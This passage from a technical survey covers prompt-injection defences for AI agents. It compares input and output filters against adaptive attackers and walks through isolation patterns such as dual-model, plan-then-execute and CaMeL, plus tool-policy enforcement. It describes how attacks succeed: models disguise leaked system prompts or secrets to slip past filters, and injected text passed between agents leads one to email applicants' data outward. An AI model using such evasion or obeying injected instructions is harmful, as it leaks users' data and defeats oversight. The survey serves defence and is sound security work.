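| Attack success with the original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
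| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Legitimate tasks completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The filter blocked about 95% of the pages with the original injections. It mostly just delayed a persistent attacker, raising the average number of attempts needed from about 10 to 17. It also reduced the user's completed work by more than 6 percentage points. Here too, the attack program got more feedback than an outsider would, since it could examine the agent's behavior on each failed attempt.

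In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, such as by sending a message or altering a file, the protected agent also completed the user's own task. A user who checked only that her request was carried out would not have noticed these attacks.

### Output filters and disguised text

Output filtering seems easier than input filtering, because the company often knows exactly what must not get out. In tests on text that models memorised in training, on system prompts and on secrets inside tool calls, exact matching was reliable against exact copies but weak against the same information in another form.

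*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocks exact copies of training text. Each time the model chooses a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list of sequences that recurred in the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token. The full method guarantees that no listed sequence appears in the output.

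The models still produced near-copies. When the filter blocked the exact sequence, they changed some spacing or punctuation or substituted a synonym, then continued the memorised text. The same thing happened in a real product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions matching public code. Given a prompt with the variable names in French, Copilot reproduced a famous function with French names. The filter sometimes missed memorised code even when the prompt was unaltered, so a company's output filter can fail without an attacker.

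Tests of system prompt extraction are closer to the office assistant's case. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested a filter that returned nothing if the reply shared any five consecutive words with the secret prompt. The filter cut the success rate of their original attack to zero on the three models they name, including GPT-4. They then modified the attack so that the model disguised its answer in a way they could reverse. The filter still blocked almost all extraction on the small model Alpaca-7B, but they recovered an average of 35% of prompts on the larger Vicuna-33B and about 72% on Llama-2-chat-70B.

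The same filter stopped fewer leaks as the models improved, because more capable models were better at following the instruction to disguise their answers. Those models are old, and a five-word match is a crude test. A multilingual judge would catch a translated prompt. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider it implausible that any filter could prevent such leaks as models become more capable, because there are so many ways to disguise a text.

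*PSM* (2025) reports that filters that match word sequences fail when the attacker asks for the prompt in translation or paraphrase. PromptKeeper, a newer output filter, instead uses a statistical test to decide whether a response contains information from the system prompt (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, 2026). If it does, the application generates a new response from a dummy prompt (*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, 2026). The latter paper also notes that most defences judge one request or response at a time, so they are poorly suited to detecting an attacker who extracts a prompt in pieces over many requests.

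Telling the model to keep its prompt secret works even less well. *Just Ask* (2026) tested four then-frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt made the extracted text only 6% less similar to the original on average. A detailed description of the known attacks reduced the similarity by 18%. The simplest precaution is to leave out of the system prompt anything that would do harm if a stranger read it, such as a password or a customer's name.

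The office assistant's main risk is leaking a secret in an outgoing message. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a GPT-4o agent a dummy secret and had it read hostile web pages. One defence, an output filter that undid common encodings before searching for the secret, worked on the encodings they had planned for but failed every time on one they had held back. A rule that let the agent send data only to approved destinations stopped every attack, because it did not depend on recognising the secret. It also blocks legitimate messages to anyone not on the list. The experiment was small and used an old model, but the reason for the difference does not depend on the model. An attacker can disguise the secret in many ways but must still get it to a destination they control.

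### What theory says about filters

Two theoretical papers try to show that poor engineering is not the only cause of these failures. Both mainly concern users who want forbidden content from a model, but much of the reasoning also applies to leaks.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that filtering by meaning is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Because a model can write programs, a filter would have to work out what an arbitrary program does, which computer scientists have long known to be impossible in general. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because real messages have limited length and a filter can refuse whatever it cannot interpret, though doing so causes more false alarms.

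Their more practical argument is that a model can hide its answer from a filter by applying a function T that the attacker knows how to undo. The filter receives only T(answer), which reveals nothing about the contents if T is a good cipher and the filter does not have the key. The argument assumes that the model can carry out T accurately and that the application will let unreadable text through. The first assumption becomes more likely to hold as models improve. A company can block text that looks encoded, but it would find it much harder to block every ordinary sentence that might have an agreed second meaning.

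An attacker could assemble a forbidden result from several answers that are each acceptable. For example, an office assistant that refuses to send a price list might still answer twenty questions about individual prices. Checking a longer history helps, but the filter still needs a way to determine which combinations are harmful.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove limits on input and output filters. It shows that there can be models for which harmful prompts are easy to construct but no efficient input filter can tell them from harmless ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cannot be solved with less than a set amount of computation. The main model has time to solve the puzzle and read the hidden request, but the smaller, faster filter does not.

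This result shows that such models can exist, not that every model in use is one of them. It depends on the cryptographic assumption and on the filter having less computing power than the model it protects. The second condition usually holds in practice, since developers choose classifiers for their small size. The attacks in the previous sections were simpler, so the theory is more useful as a reason not to expect a perfect filter than as a description of what attackers do.

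None of these arguments applies to a rule that lets the assistant pay only the accounts on a list, because the code that enforces it compares account numbers and does not need to interpret any text.

### Repeated attempts

Defences are often advertised with the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

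1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the Claude Opus 4.5 figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite, p is 0.047, so the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates, in the table below, were lower. The formula can also be applied to Chen and colleagues' tests of newer models, though their first attempt was a stock injection and later ones were revised to target the particular model.

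| Model | Success at first attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 65.23% | 27% |

The gap with Opus 4.5 probably arises because some cases are much harder than others. Attacks succeed early on the easy cases, so later attempts are made on cases where they rarely or never succeed. A simple example closely reproduces the numbers. If attacks had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of cases and never succeeded in the other 37%, the expected rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Many other mixtures would also fit, so this does not show that 37% of cases are safe.

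Stock injections hardly ever worked on GPT-5.5, but the attacker's revised ones did, so the final success rate was more than twice what the formula predicts. Sonnet 5 faced the same attack program and resisted it far better than its first-attempt rate would suggest. Choosing between the two on first-attempt rates alone would have favored GPT-5.5, which proved weaker under sustained attack.

A reviewer should therefore ask for success rates at several numbers of attempts rather than try to calculate them from the single-attempt rate. The single-attempt rate is still useful for estimating how often a widely circulated attack will succeed. For the office assistant's payment tool, where one success could be very expensive, even the 31% for Sonnet 5 is far too high to rely on the model alone. The rate was 7.9% for attacks that had to change something rather than just alter an answer, but a company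 would probably not accept that for fraudulent payments either.

### The case for filters and model training

Filters are still worth using because they are cheap and fast. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their classifier at about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models they tested as judges, and it takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page. Defences that control an agent's actions can cost much more. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that some of these controls cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, or refused so many complex tasks that the agent became unusable. In the same tests, text filters were efficient but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

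A well-chosen filter also leaves the assistant's functions intact, so the user can still write to new customers and the assistant can still read suppliers' invoices. Horizon-Labs stopped none of Liu's AgentDojo tasks and 1.6% of those in τ-bench. Both are simulated environments with tidy data, so the 6-point loss in Chen and colleagues' test may be closer to the loss for a web assistant. Removing access to the web or the mailbox would still make the assistant far less useful than filtering would.

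The strongest argument for filters seems to be that they cover harm that permissions do not, such as a misleading answer, which involves no tool call to refuse. Narisetty and colleagues call this a content failure, and use "authorisation failure" for an agent doing something harmful. A filter could catch the hostile page behind a misleading answer, or the answer itself. But with Chen and colleagues' filter in place, attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer still succeeded 91% of the time within 64 attempts, compared with 67% for attacks that had to change something else. So filters are the main external protection against misleading answers, but not a strong one.

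Most attacks that an ordinary company encounters may not be so persistent. Chen and colleagues collected injections from live websites and replayed them unchanged against seven models. The injections worked on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. A filter that removes most of these stock injections is useful. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

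Training the main model to ignore injected instructions has some of the same advantages, since it adds no extra step and needs no list of permitted actions, but it has the same weakness against attackers who adapt. Meta SecAlign, a model trained for this purpose, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96%. Models now differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Within 64 attempts, Chen and colleagues succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 31% of tasks and against Kimi K2 on 95%. They did not test how much of that difference comes from security training, but it is larger than any improvement their filter achieved. A company with a fixed budget might gain more from choosing a resistant model than from adding a filter to a weak one.

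A filter can also help protect a good model, because a separate check can catch attacks that the model would follow while doing a task. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models do tasks on hostile pages and, separately, check the same pages for injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when asked only to look for one.

### Jobs to give a filter

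For the office assistant, an input filter can screen incoming mail, shared files and web pages for known attacks before the main model reads them. Liu advises choosing a filter by testing it on the application's own tool results and counting how many tasks its false alarms would stop. The company should also check what text the filter's developers trained it on. The test needs repeating because new types of attack keep appearing. Chen and colleagues found new combinations of technique, placement and goal in every quarter of 2026.

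Silently dropping a flagged message may be the wrong response, since a false alarm could hide a real invoice. The assistant could instead show the user that it has set the message aside, or finish the current task with its payment and mail tools switched off. A false alarm would then cause some inconvenience, but no message would be lost. Flags can also warn the company of an attack, because an attacker who needs many attempts will probably trigger several, and a burst of them from one source gives the company a chance to respond before an attempt succeeds.

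Pattern rules in output filters suit data with a fixed form, such as card numbers, access keys and image addresses. They will catch accidents and careless attacks. They should not be the only control that keeps mailbox data from reaching an outside address, because a model can rewrite a secret in a form the rule does not match, and the redaction in Agentforce failed even on data with a fixed form. A judge model can check replies for misleading or abusive text, where no permission rule would help and an occasional miss is tolerable.

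A filter should not decide whether a payment goes out or who receives a confidential file. Those decisions need a check that still works after the filter has missed an attack and the main model has followed the attacker's instructions.

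## Routing untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

An undetected attack can leave a payment decision unaffected if the model that chose the payment never read the attacker's text, or read it only after choosing. Several designs ensure this by controlling which model reads what, and when. They don't need to recognise an attack to protect against it, but each makes some tasks impossible.

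### The rule and its simplest form

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the rule that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The model's output must also be safe for whatever receives it, so a reply should not carry private data out in a link or steer a later session. Willison, reviewing the designs in June 2025, put the risk more starkly, saying he would assume that anyone who gets text into a prompt has complete control over what the model produces next, including its tool calls.

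Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can follow this rule while it relies on current kinds of language model, but they think an agent built for one application can.

The simplest way to follow the rule is to switch off the dangerous tools before the model reads anything untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a computer-checked proof that if the application has permanently revoked every tool an injection could call by the time the model first reads untrusted text, an injection leaks nothing that the agent's own task would not have leaked. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as a fraudulent payment.

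The office assistant has to lose its mail tool before it opens the first message. If it still has the tool while it reads a stranger's message and then a confidential file, an injected call can send the file out. Revoking the tool between the two reads still exposes whatever the assistant had in memory before it opened the message.

An assistant restricted in this way could summarise emails but not reply to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, most of which let the assistant do more.

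### Choosing from a menu

In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into one or more predefined tool calls, and the results never return to the model. A customer service chatbot might link to the customer's last order or send her to the password-change page. The office assistant could open the printer supplier's latest message on the user's screen.

The supplier's message cannot cause a tool call, because no model reads it. If the user pastes an attack into her own request, it could still make the model pick the wrong item from the menu, so every item should be safe to run by mistake.

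This pattern rules out summaries and any other task in which the assistant has to judge what a document says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also considered it for an assistant that searches a computer's files. Developers would have to write most of the search into the predefined commands, and users would lose the flexible natural-language search that made a model attractive.

### Planning before reading

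A **plan-then-execute** agent writes its whole list of tool calls from the user's request, before it reads anything else. Tool results can then supply content for those calls but cannot add new ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that sends a message to John Doe's address with the body left blank.

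Anyone who can send the user a meeting invitation can put text in her calendar. That text may change the message John Doe receives, for example by adding a fake meeting. It cannot add a third call or send the schedule to someone else.

The recipient's address is safe here only because it was in the plan from the start. If the user had written "my boss" and the assistant had to search the mailbox for the address, a stranger could have supplied a false one in a message. A harmless-looking plan can also go wrong if its actions are given the wrong arguments. For example, an assistant that has committed only to searching for and moving files could still move confidential files to a public network drive.

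*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter version. The planning model receives only the request and the tool documentation, and commits to every call that changes something before a second stage gathers information with read-only tools. Ordinary code then allows each committed call only if every argument that determines whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, exactly matches a value in the user's request. If the value appears only in something the agent has read, the application asks the user to confirm it. The code does not restrict message bodies.

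CapLite was tested on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, though this count excludes attacks that aim only to put a sentence in the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not try to stop. With no attack present, the agents completed 28.1% of tasks with CapLite and 59.4% without it. In 43% of the failures with CapLite, the plan left out a call the task needed. Stronger models would probably plan better, so the loss for a commercial assistant may be smaller.

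Plan-then-execute rules out tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such tasks are rare for a mail and calendar assistant. That may be optimistic, since people do ask assistants to follow an attached checklist. Wang and colleagues found that AgentDojo lacks requests of this kind.

### One reader per document

In the **map-reduce** pattern, the application gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a very restricted answer. A second step combines the answers. The pattern is named after a method of splitting large computations across many machines.

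Suppose a user asks for this month's invoices to be sent to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each shared file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The application collects the files marked yes, and another model writes the covering message and sends them. Instructions hidden in a hostile file can cause that file to be marked as an invoice, but an attacker could do the same by uploading a fake invoice. The instructions cannot affect how the other files are judged. The model that sends the message must attach the files without reading them, or the instructions will reach a model with tools.

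The pattern suits sorting and scoring. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to job applications, where each isolated model turns one résumé into fixed fields or a score. A dishonest applicant can inflate their own score but cannot lower anyone else's. The pattern does not suit tasks that require reading several documents together, such as finding contradictions between two suppliers' contracts.

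Routing untrusted text to a separate model is safer when that model's answers can express less. A yes, a no or a number leaves no room for an instruction, but short free text is harder to judge. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only a formal description of each function, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether a creative attacker could still fit an instruction into a function name that short. A cautious designer would use a fixed list of permitted answers wherever the task allows.

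### Handling text without seeing it

Willison (2023) proposed the **dual model** pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, while considering how to build an assistant with access to his own private data. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses actions. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes material between them and runs the tools.

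The privileged model refers to untrusted text by the name of a variable, much as a clerk can forward a sealed envelope. For the schedule request, the process would be as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar. The orchestrator fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and reports only that $VAR1 now exists.
2. The privileged model asks for $VAR1 as a short list. The orchestrator gives the calendar text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
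3. The privileged model asks to send $VAR2 to John Doe. The orchestrator replaces the name with the stored text as it makes the call.

A malicious calendar entry can control the quarantined model's entire output, $VAR2. The privileged model never receives that text, so the entry cannot change the recipient or add a step. In Dongol's analysis of this pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer.

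A corrupted answer can still do harm. For example, John Doe might receive a request, apparently from his employee, to approve a payment, or text aimed at his own assistant. The quarantined model can also leak anything it was given, such as in a reply it drafts to an outsider, so it should receive only the text the step needs.

The variables also need care when they determine where something is sent. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the privileged model uses that address as a recipient without seeing it. An attacker who controls the text can therefore choose the recipient. The privileged model cannot detect this, so the mail tool needs a separate rule to catch it.

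This pattern makes it harder for the assistant to respond to what it reads. The privileged model cannot choose how to handle a complaint that it receives only as the variable $VAR1. It can get the quarantined model to check whether the complaint concerns a late delivery, provided the answer is restricted to yes or no, but the developer or the privileged model has to specify that question in advance.

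### Writing a program first

The **code-then-execute** pattern replaces the privileged model's step-by-step requests with a complete program, written before anything untrusted arrives. A program for the schedule request might look like this:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
message = quarantined_model("Make a short list", schedule)
send_mail(to="john.doe@company.com", body=message)
```

As before, an attacker can use the calendar to change only the text in `message`, because the address is in the program. The advantage of a program is that it can contain loops and conditions. For example, it can send a note to each of the user's regular collaborators even when their number isn't known in advance.

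CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Its privileged model writes the program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the interpreter stores the quarantined model's answers as tagged variables, so the privileged model never receives them. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them against a policy before each tool call.

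The privileged model has to write code to handle tool results it will never see. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description before their tests worked reasonably well. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

Conditions in the program give an attacker some influence over which path it takes. If the program pays invoices under £500 automatically and asks the user about larger ones, it will pay a false invoice for £490 without asking. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose among the program's existing paths but cannot add one, so a reviewer should treat every path as one an attacker may select.

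CaMeL has difficulty paying invoices because the account number is in a message from outside. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes the payment rule that CaMeL used on AgentDojo, which requires the recipient to come from the user. This rule would block payment of a genuine bill whose bank details were in an email. It doesn't require the amount to come from the user, so text the agent looked up could inflate a payment to the right person. The office assistant would do better to take account numbers from the company's own list of suppliers.

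### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, in its original evaluation with OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Two later studies found larger losses.

| Source | Test and models | Fall in tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues | AgentDojo, o3 | 7 points | 2.8 times |
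| Xu and colleagues | AgentDojo, 15 open-weight models | 34.5 points | 3.3 times |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | AssetOpsBench, average of five models | 21.6 points | Not given |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 only | 13.4 points | Not given |

AssetOpsBench tests a group of agents on multi-step professional tasks, so its results are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's, but the general pattern is fairly clear. CaMeL depends on the model writing a working program without seeing the data, which weak models often cannot do. Only 20 of the 13,935 attacks in Xu and colleagues' tests succeeded, but one small model failed in 68% of its attempts to produce a program that ran. The performance loss should keep shrinking as models get better at writing code, though 13 points is still a large loss.

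The benefit is harder to measure on strong models, because old attacks no longer work on them. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and none succeeded. They had chosen the attacks in advance, and they warn that the result does not mean the model is immune. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks eventually succeeded against the same model on most tasks.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that, on newly written test cases, CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks but completed only 27.5% of tasks, while one text filter let through 7.5% and completed 90%. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in attacks may be one success against three. The difference in completed tasks is too large to attribute to the small sample. Where an occasional successful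 attack is tolerable, the filter looks like the better choice. For payments, the attacks that matter are those adapted to the filter, which this test did not include.

### Removing the request from the context

The sixth pattern, **context minimisation**, deals with attacks in the user's own prompt. The application deletes text from the context once it is no longer needed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to give her a large discount. The model first turns her request into a database query. The application then removes the request, so the model that writes the reply receives only the offers from the database.

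An attacker can still influence the query, and anything derived from the prompt can carry the attack further. In a medical example, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, the application deletes what the patient wrote, and the model then explains a doctor's diagnosis. If the symptom summary is still in the context, an instruction could survive inside it. Removing the summary as well prevents this, but the explanation can then no longer respond to anything the patient said. The pattern is therefore unsuitable for most conversation, where later answers depend on earlier wording.

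For the office assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it, this pattern mainly helps when she pastes in text from a stranger.

### When agents pass work to each other

A company might divide the office assistant into several agents, with one that takes requests and others that handle mail, files and payments. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed, using three agents running on GPT-5.2, that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie, a colleague, on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an injection, and the coordinating agent had the records summarised without its privileged model seeing them.

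The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instruction to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injected text and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that a hierarchy of such agents is vulnerable if any tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely use one tool's results in instructions to another.

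Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two separate inputs. One takes instructions, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other takes data as variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, attack success averaged 12.9% across five models with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Adding the second input lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points, beyond the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

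*Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, by the access-control software vendor ConductorOne, describes a similar extension for agents that approve or deny employees' access requests. The extension divides the agents into several levels of clearance instead of two.

### Isolation between apps

Splitting the system by app instead of by trust helps when an assistant uses apps from different suppliers. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own model and memory in a separate process, called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, selects an app to handle it, and passes that app only the data it needs.

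Suppose the mail app needs a file from a cloud drive app. The two cannot communicate directly. The mail app requests a function from the hub, and the hub returns the format the request must follow. The mail app sends its request in that format, the hub relays it, and the response returns the same way. Ordinary code handles every message and drops malformed ones. The user must approve three of the six steps, but she can save her preferences to avoid being prompted every time.

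On a set of standard test requests, IsolateGPT matched the functions of an ordinary assistant and took less than 30% longer for about three-quarters of them. Code can check a date or a whole number, but the user has to screen free text, and the hub warns her if the request was not part of its plan. *ACE* (2025) later reported attacks on IsolateGPT's planning and execution that used hostile app output and app descriptions, so the models in the hub need protection too.

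Wu and colleagues do not try to stop attacks that stay inside one app. This is a serious limit for the office assistant, because its mail app alone has the whole lethal trifecta. Isolation would keep a hostile email away from the bank and the shared files, but the mail app would need one of the other patterns internally.

### Plans that have to change

All these designs work best when the agent can plan its steps from the request alone. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that this is often unrealistic. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service whose address has changed. With a fixed plan, it can only repeat the failed call. A fixed plan is even less suitable for fixing software bugs, because each test result determines what the agent should do next. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require a change of plan, so CaMeL's scores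 there probably understate how much it would reduce performance on tasks that do.

One proposed design has four main components. An orchestrator writes a plan and a policy for the task, and an approver checks both. An executor turns the plan into tool calls, which a policy enforcer allows or refuses. The orchestrator can then revise the plan based on the results, and the approver checks each revision.

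This lets untrusted text influence the plan again, which the dual model pattern was designed to prevent. Xiang and colleagues want to limit this danger by restricting what the approver sees. If the approver is a model, it should receive a structured description of the proposed change and never the web page or message that prompted it. Before a result arrives, a model could also write a small program to check it. For a request to find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program would accept only a number from the right cell of the right table. An attacker who controls the page could still put a false number in that cell.

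They concede that they can't guarantee complete security when a model makes security decisions. They aim to make easy attacks fail and difficult ones require a lot of effort. That seems reasonable for a coding agent, which could do very little with a fixed plan. The office assistant needs this compromise less, because it can stop and ask the user when a plan fails. The user would probably prefer an interruption to an assistant that changes its payment plans because of something it read.

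### Chrome's separate critic

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's browser agent, which can shop or fill in forms for the user. The agent's planning model reads web pages, but a second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees only a description of each proposed action and no page content. The critic checks the action against the user's goal and can veto it. Parker says the dual model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic.

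Chrome's arrangement differs from both because a model that has read untrusted text still chooses the actions. Text on a page cannot reach the critic directly, but it can influence the planner, which writes the actions that the critic judges. The critic should stop an action unrelated to the user's goal. It seems less likely to notice one that fits the goal but has a wrong detail, such as a more expensive version of the shirt the user wanted. But this arrangement lets the agent adapt to whatever it finds, and a web agent with a fixed plan could not do much.

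The design also limits which websites the agent can use. A gating function, which does not see page content either, decides which sites are relevant to the task. Some of these sites are read-only for the agent, and it can click and type on the others. Ordinary code blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

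In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content. In several products, including Chrome with Gemini, an attacker who controlled the agent could have bypassed that barrier. The researchers demonstrated a complete theft only on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Products that gave their models limited page information in a fixed format were safer but could do less.

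*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August for business customers, again describes the critic and the limits on websites, along with a stop for human approval before high-stakes actions. Google gives no attack success rates for the critic in either account, so its contribution is hard to judge.

### Choosing a pattern by task

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, and an office assistant could use a different one for each kind of request. The choice has to be based only on the request and made before the assistant opens any mail. Where several patterns would work, the one that lets an attacker change the least is usually preferable.

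| Task for the office assistant | Pattern | What an attacker can still change | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's latest message | Action selector | Only the message itself | Summaries and any judgement of content |
| Send today's schedule to a named person | Plan then execute | The body of the message | Steps that depend on what the calendar says |
| Forward this month's invoices to accounts | Map-reduce | Whether the attacker's own file is included | Comparisons between files |
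| Summarise the morning's mail on screen | Dual model | The summary | Automatic follow-up on what the mail says |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Code then execute, with account numbers from the company's list | The amount, and which path the program takes | Automatic payment of new suppliers |
| Look up prices for a query pasted from a stranger | Context minimisation | The search terms | Replies that refer back to the stranger's wording |
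| Use add-ons from several suppliers | One isolated model per app | Anything the affected app can do alone | Some speed, and time spent on approvals |
| Follow the steps in an attached checklist | None of the six; the user approves each change of plan | Any step she approves without noticing | Unattended work |

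## Limiting which tools may be called, with what arguments and credentials

Untrusted text can affect details such as the amount of a payment even when it never reaches the model that chooses actions. An application can restrict those details by checking each tool call against rules before running it. It can also run the call with credentials that give access to little beyond what the call needs, which limits the damage if the rules contain a mistake.

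### Where the policy check sits

The policy check compares the name and arguments of each tool call the model makes with a list of rules before the call runs. It does not process the email or web page that led to the call, so instructions an attacker puts there cannot override the rules.

Every call has to pass through the check, but it is easy to leave gaps. A company might check tools from outside suppliers but forget those built into the agent. Or it might restrict the mail tool but leave the model a tool for running commands, which can also send mail.

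The check should refuse any call that no rule allows. If it refused only calls that a rule forbids, the model could use any newly added tool until somebody restricted it, and an attacker might notice the omission first. When calls are refused by default, a missing rule blocks a legitimate task and the user complains, which is a much less harmful way to find the mistake.

Ordinary code should decide whether a tool call is allowed. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, recommends putting authorisation in downstream systems, such as the mail server or payment service, rather than in the model. Excessive agency means that a model has broader permissions than is safe, so someone can trick it into doing harm. It rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt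 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, which backs the list and sells agent security, as saying that experts and incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

A model that approved tool calls would have to interpret text, which is the weakness attackers exploit. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues that models "generate plausible language, not deterministic, authoritative decisions". Developers can use an existing rule engine instead of writing their own. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a check built on the open-source program Open Policy Agent, under the rule that "an agent never approves its own action".

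Checking tool calls in both the application and the service behind each tool is worthwhile because the two have different information. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends that back-end services authenticate and authorise every request that a model triggers. A payment service can ensure that the company pays only approved suppliers. But it has no record that the user asked only for a summary of her mail, so it would allow an unrequested payment to an approved supplier. The application has the user's request and can block the payment.

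### How Progent writes and changes its rules

A mail tool can be necessary for one request and dangerous for another, so a single set of rules for every request will be too loose or too strict. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), a model drafts a policy for each request, and ordinary code then enforces it.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, measure a list's length or match a text pattern. Rules that forbid calls take effect before rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A rule also has a fallback, which stops the agent, asks the user what to do or returns an error message to the model. The default is an error message with the reason for the refusal and a reminder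 of the user's task, so the model can carry on.

The drafting model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any untrusted data. But an agent often learns partway through a task that it needs another tool. After each tool call, a model decides, without seeing the call's result, whether the policy might need to change. If it might, a model that sees the result drafts a new policy. An attacker's text in the result could influence the draft, so Progent compares the draft with the current policy before using it.

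Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions on numbers and text can all hold at once. Here the solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would refuse. If there is none, the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it at once. If there is one, the change needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another is therefore an expansion, even though the policy still has only one recipient.

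Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow, whatever an attacker gets the drafting model to write.

### From a to-do list to a blocked message

In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The request alone doesn't reveal which tools the task needs.

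| What the agent does | What it finds | Change to the policy | How the solver classes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Only the user's request | Allow a mail search with that sender and subject | First policy, so no comparison |
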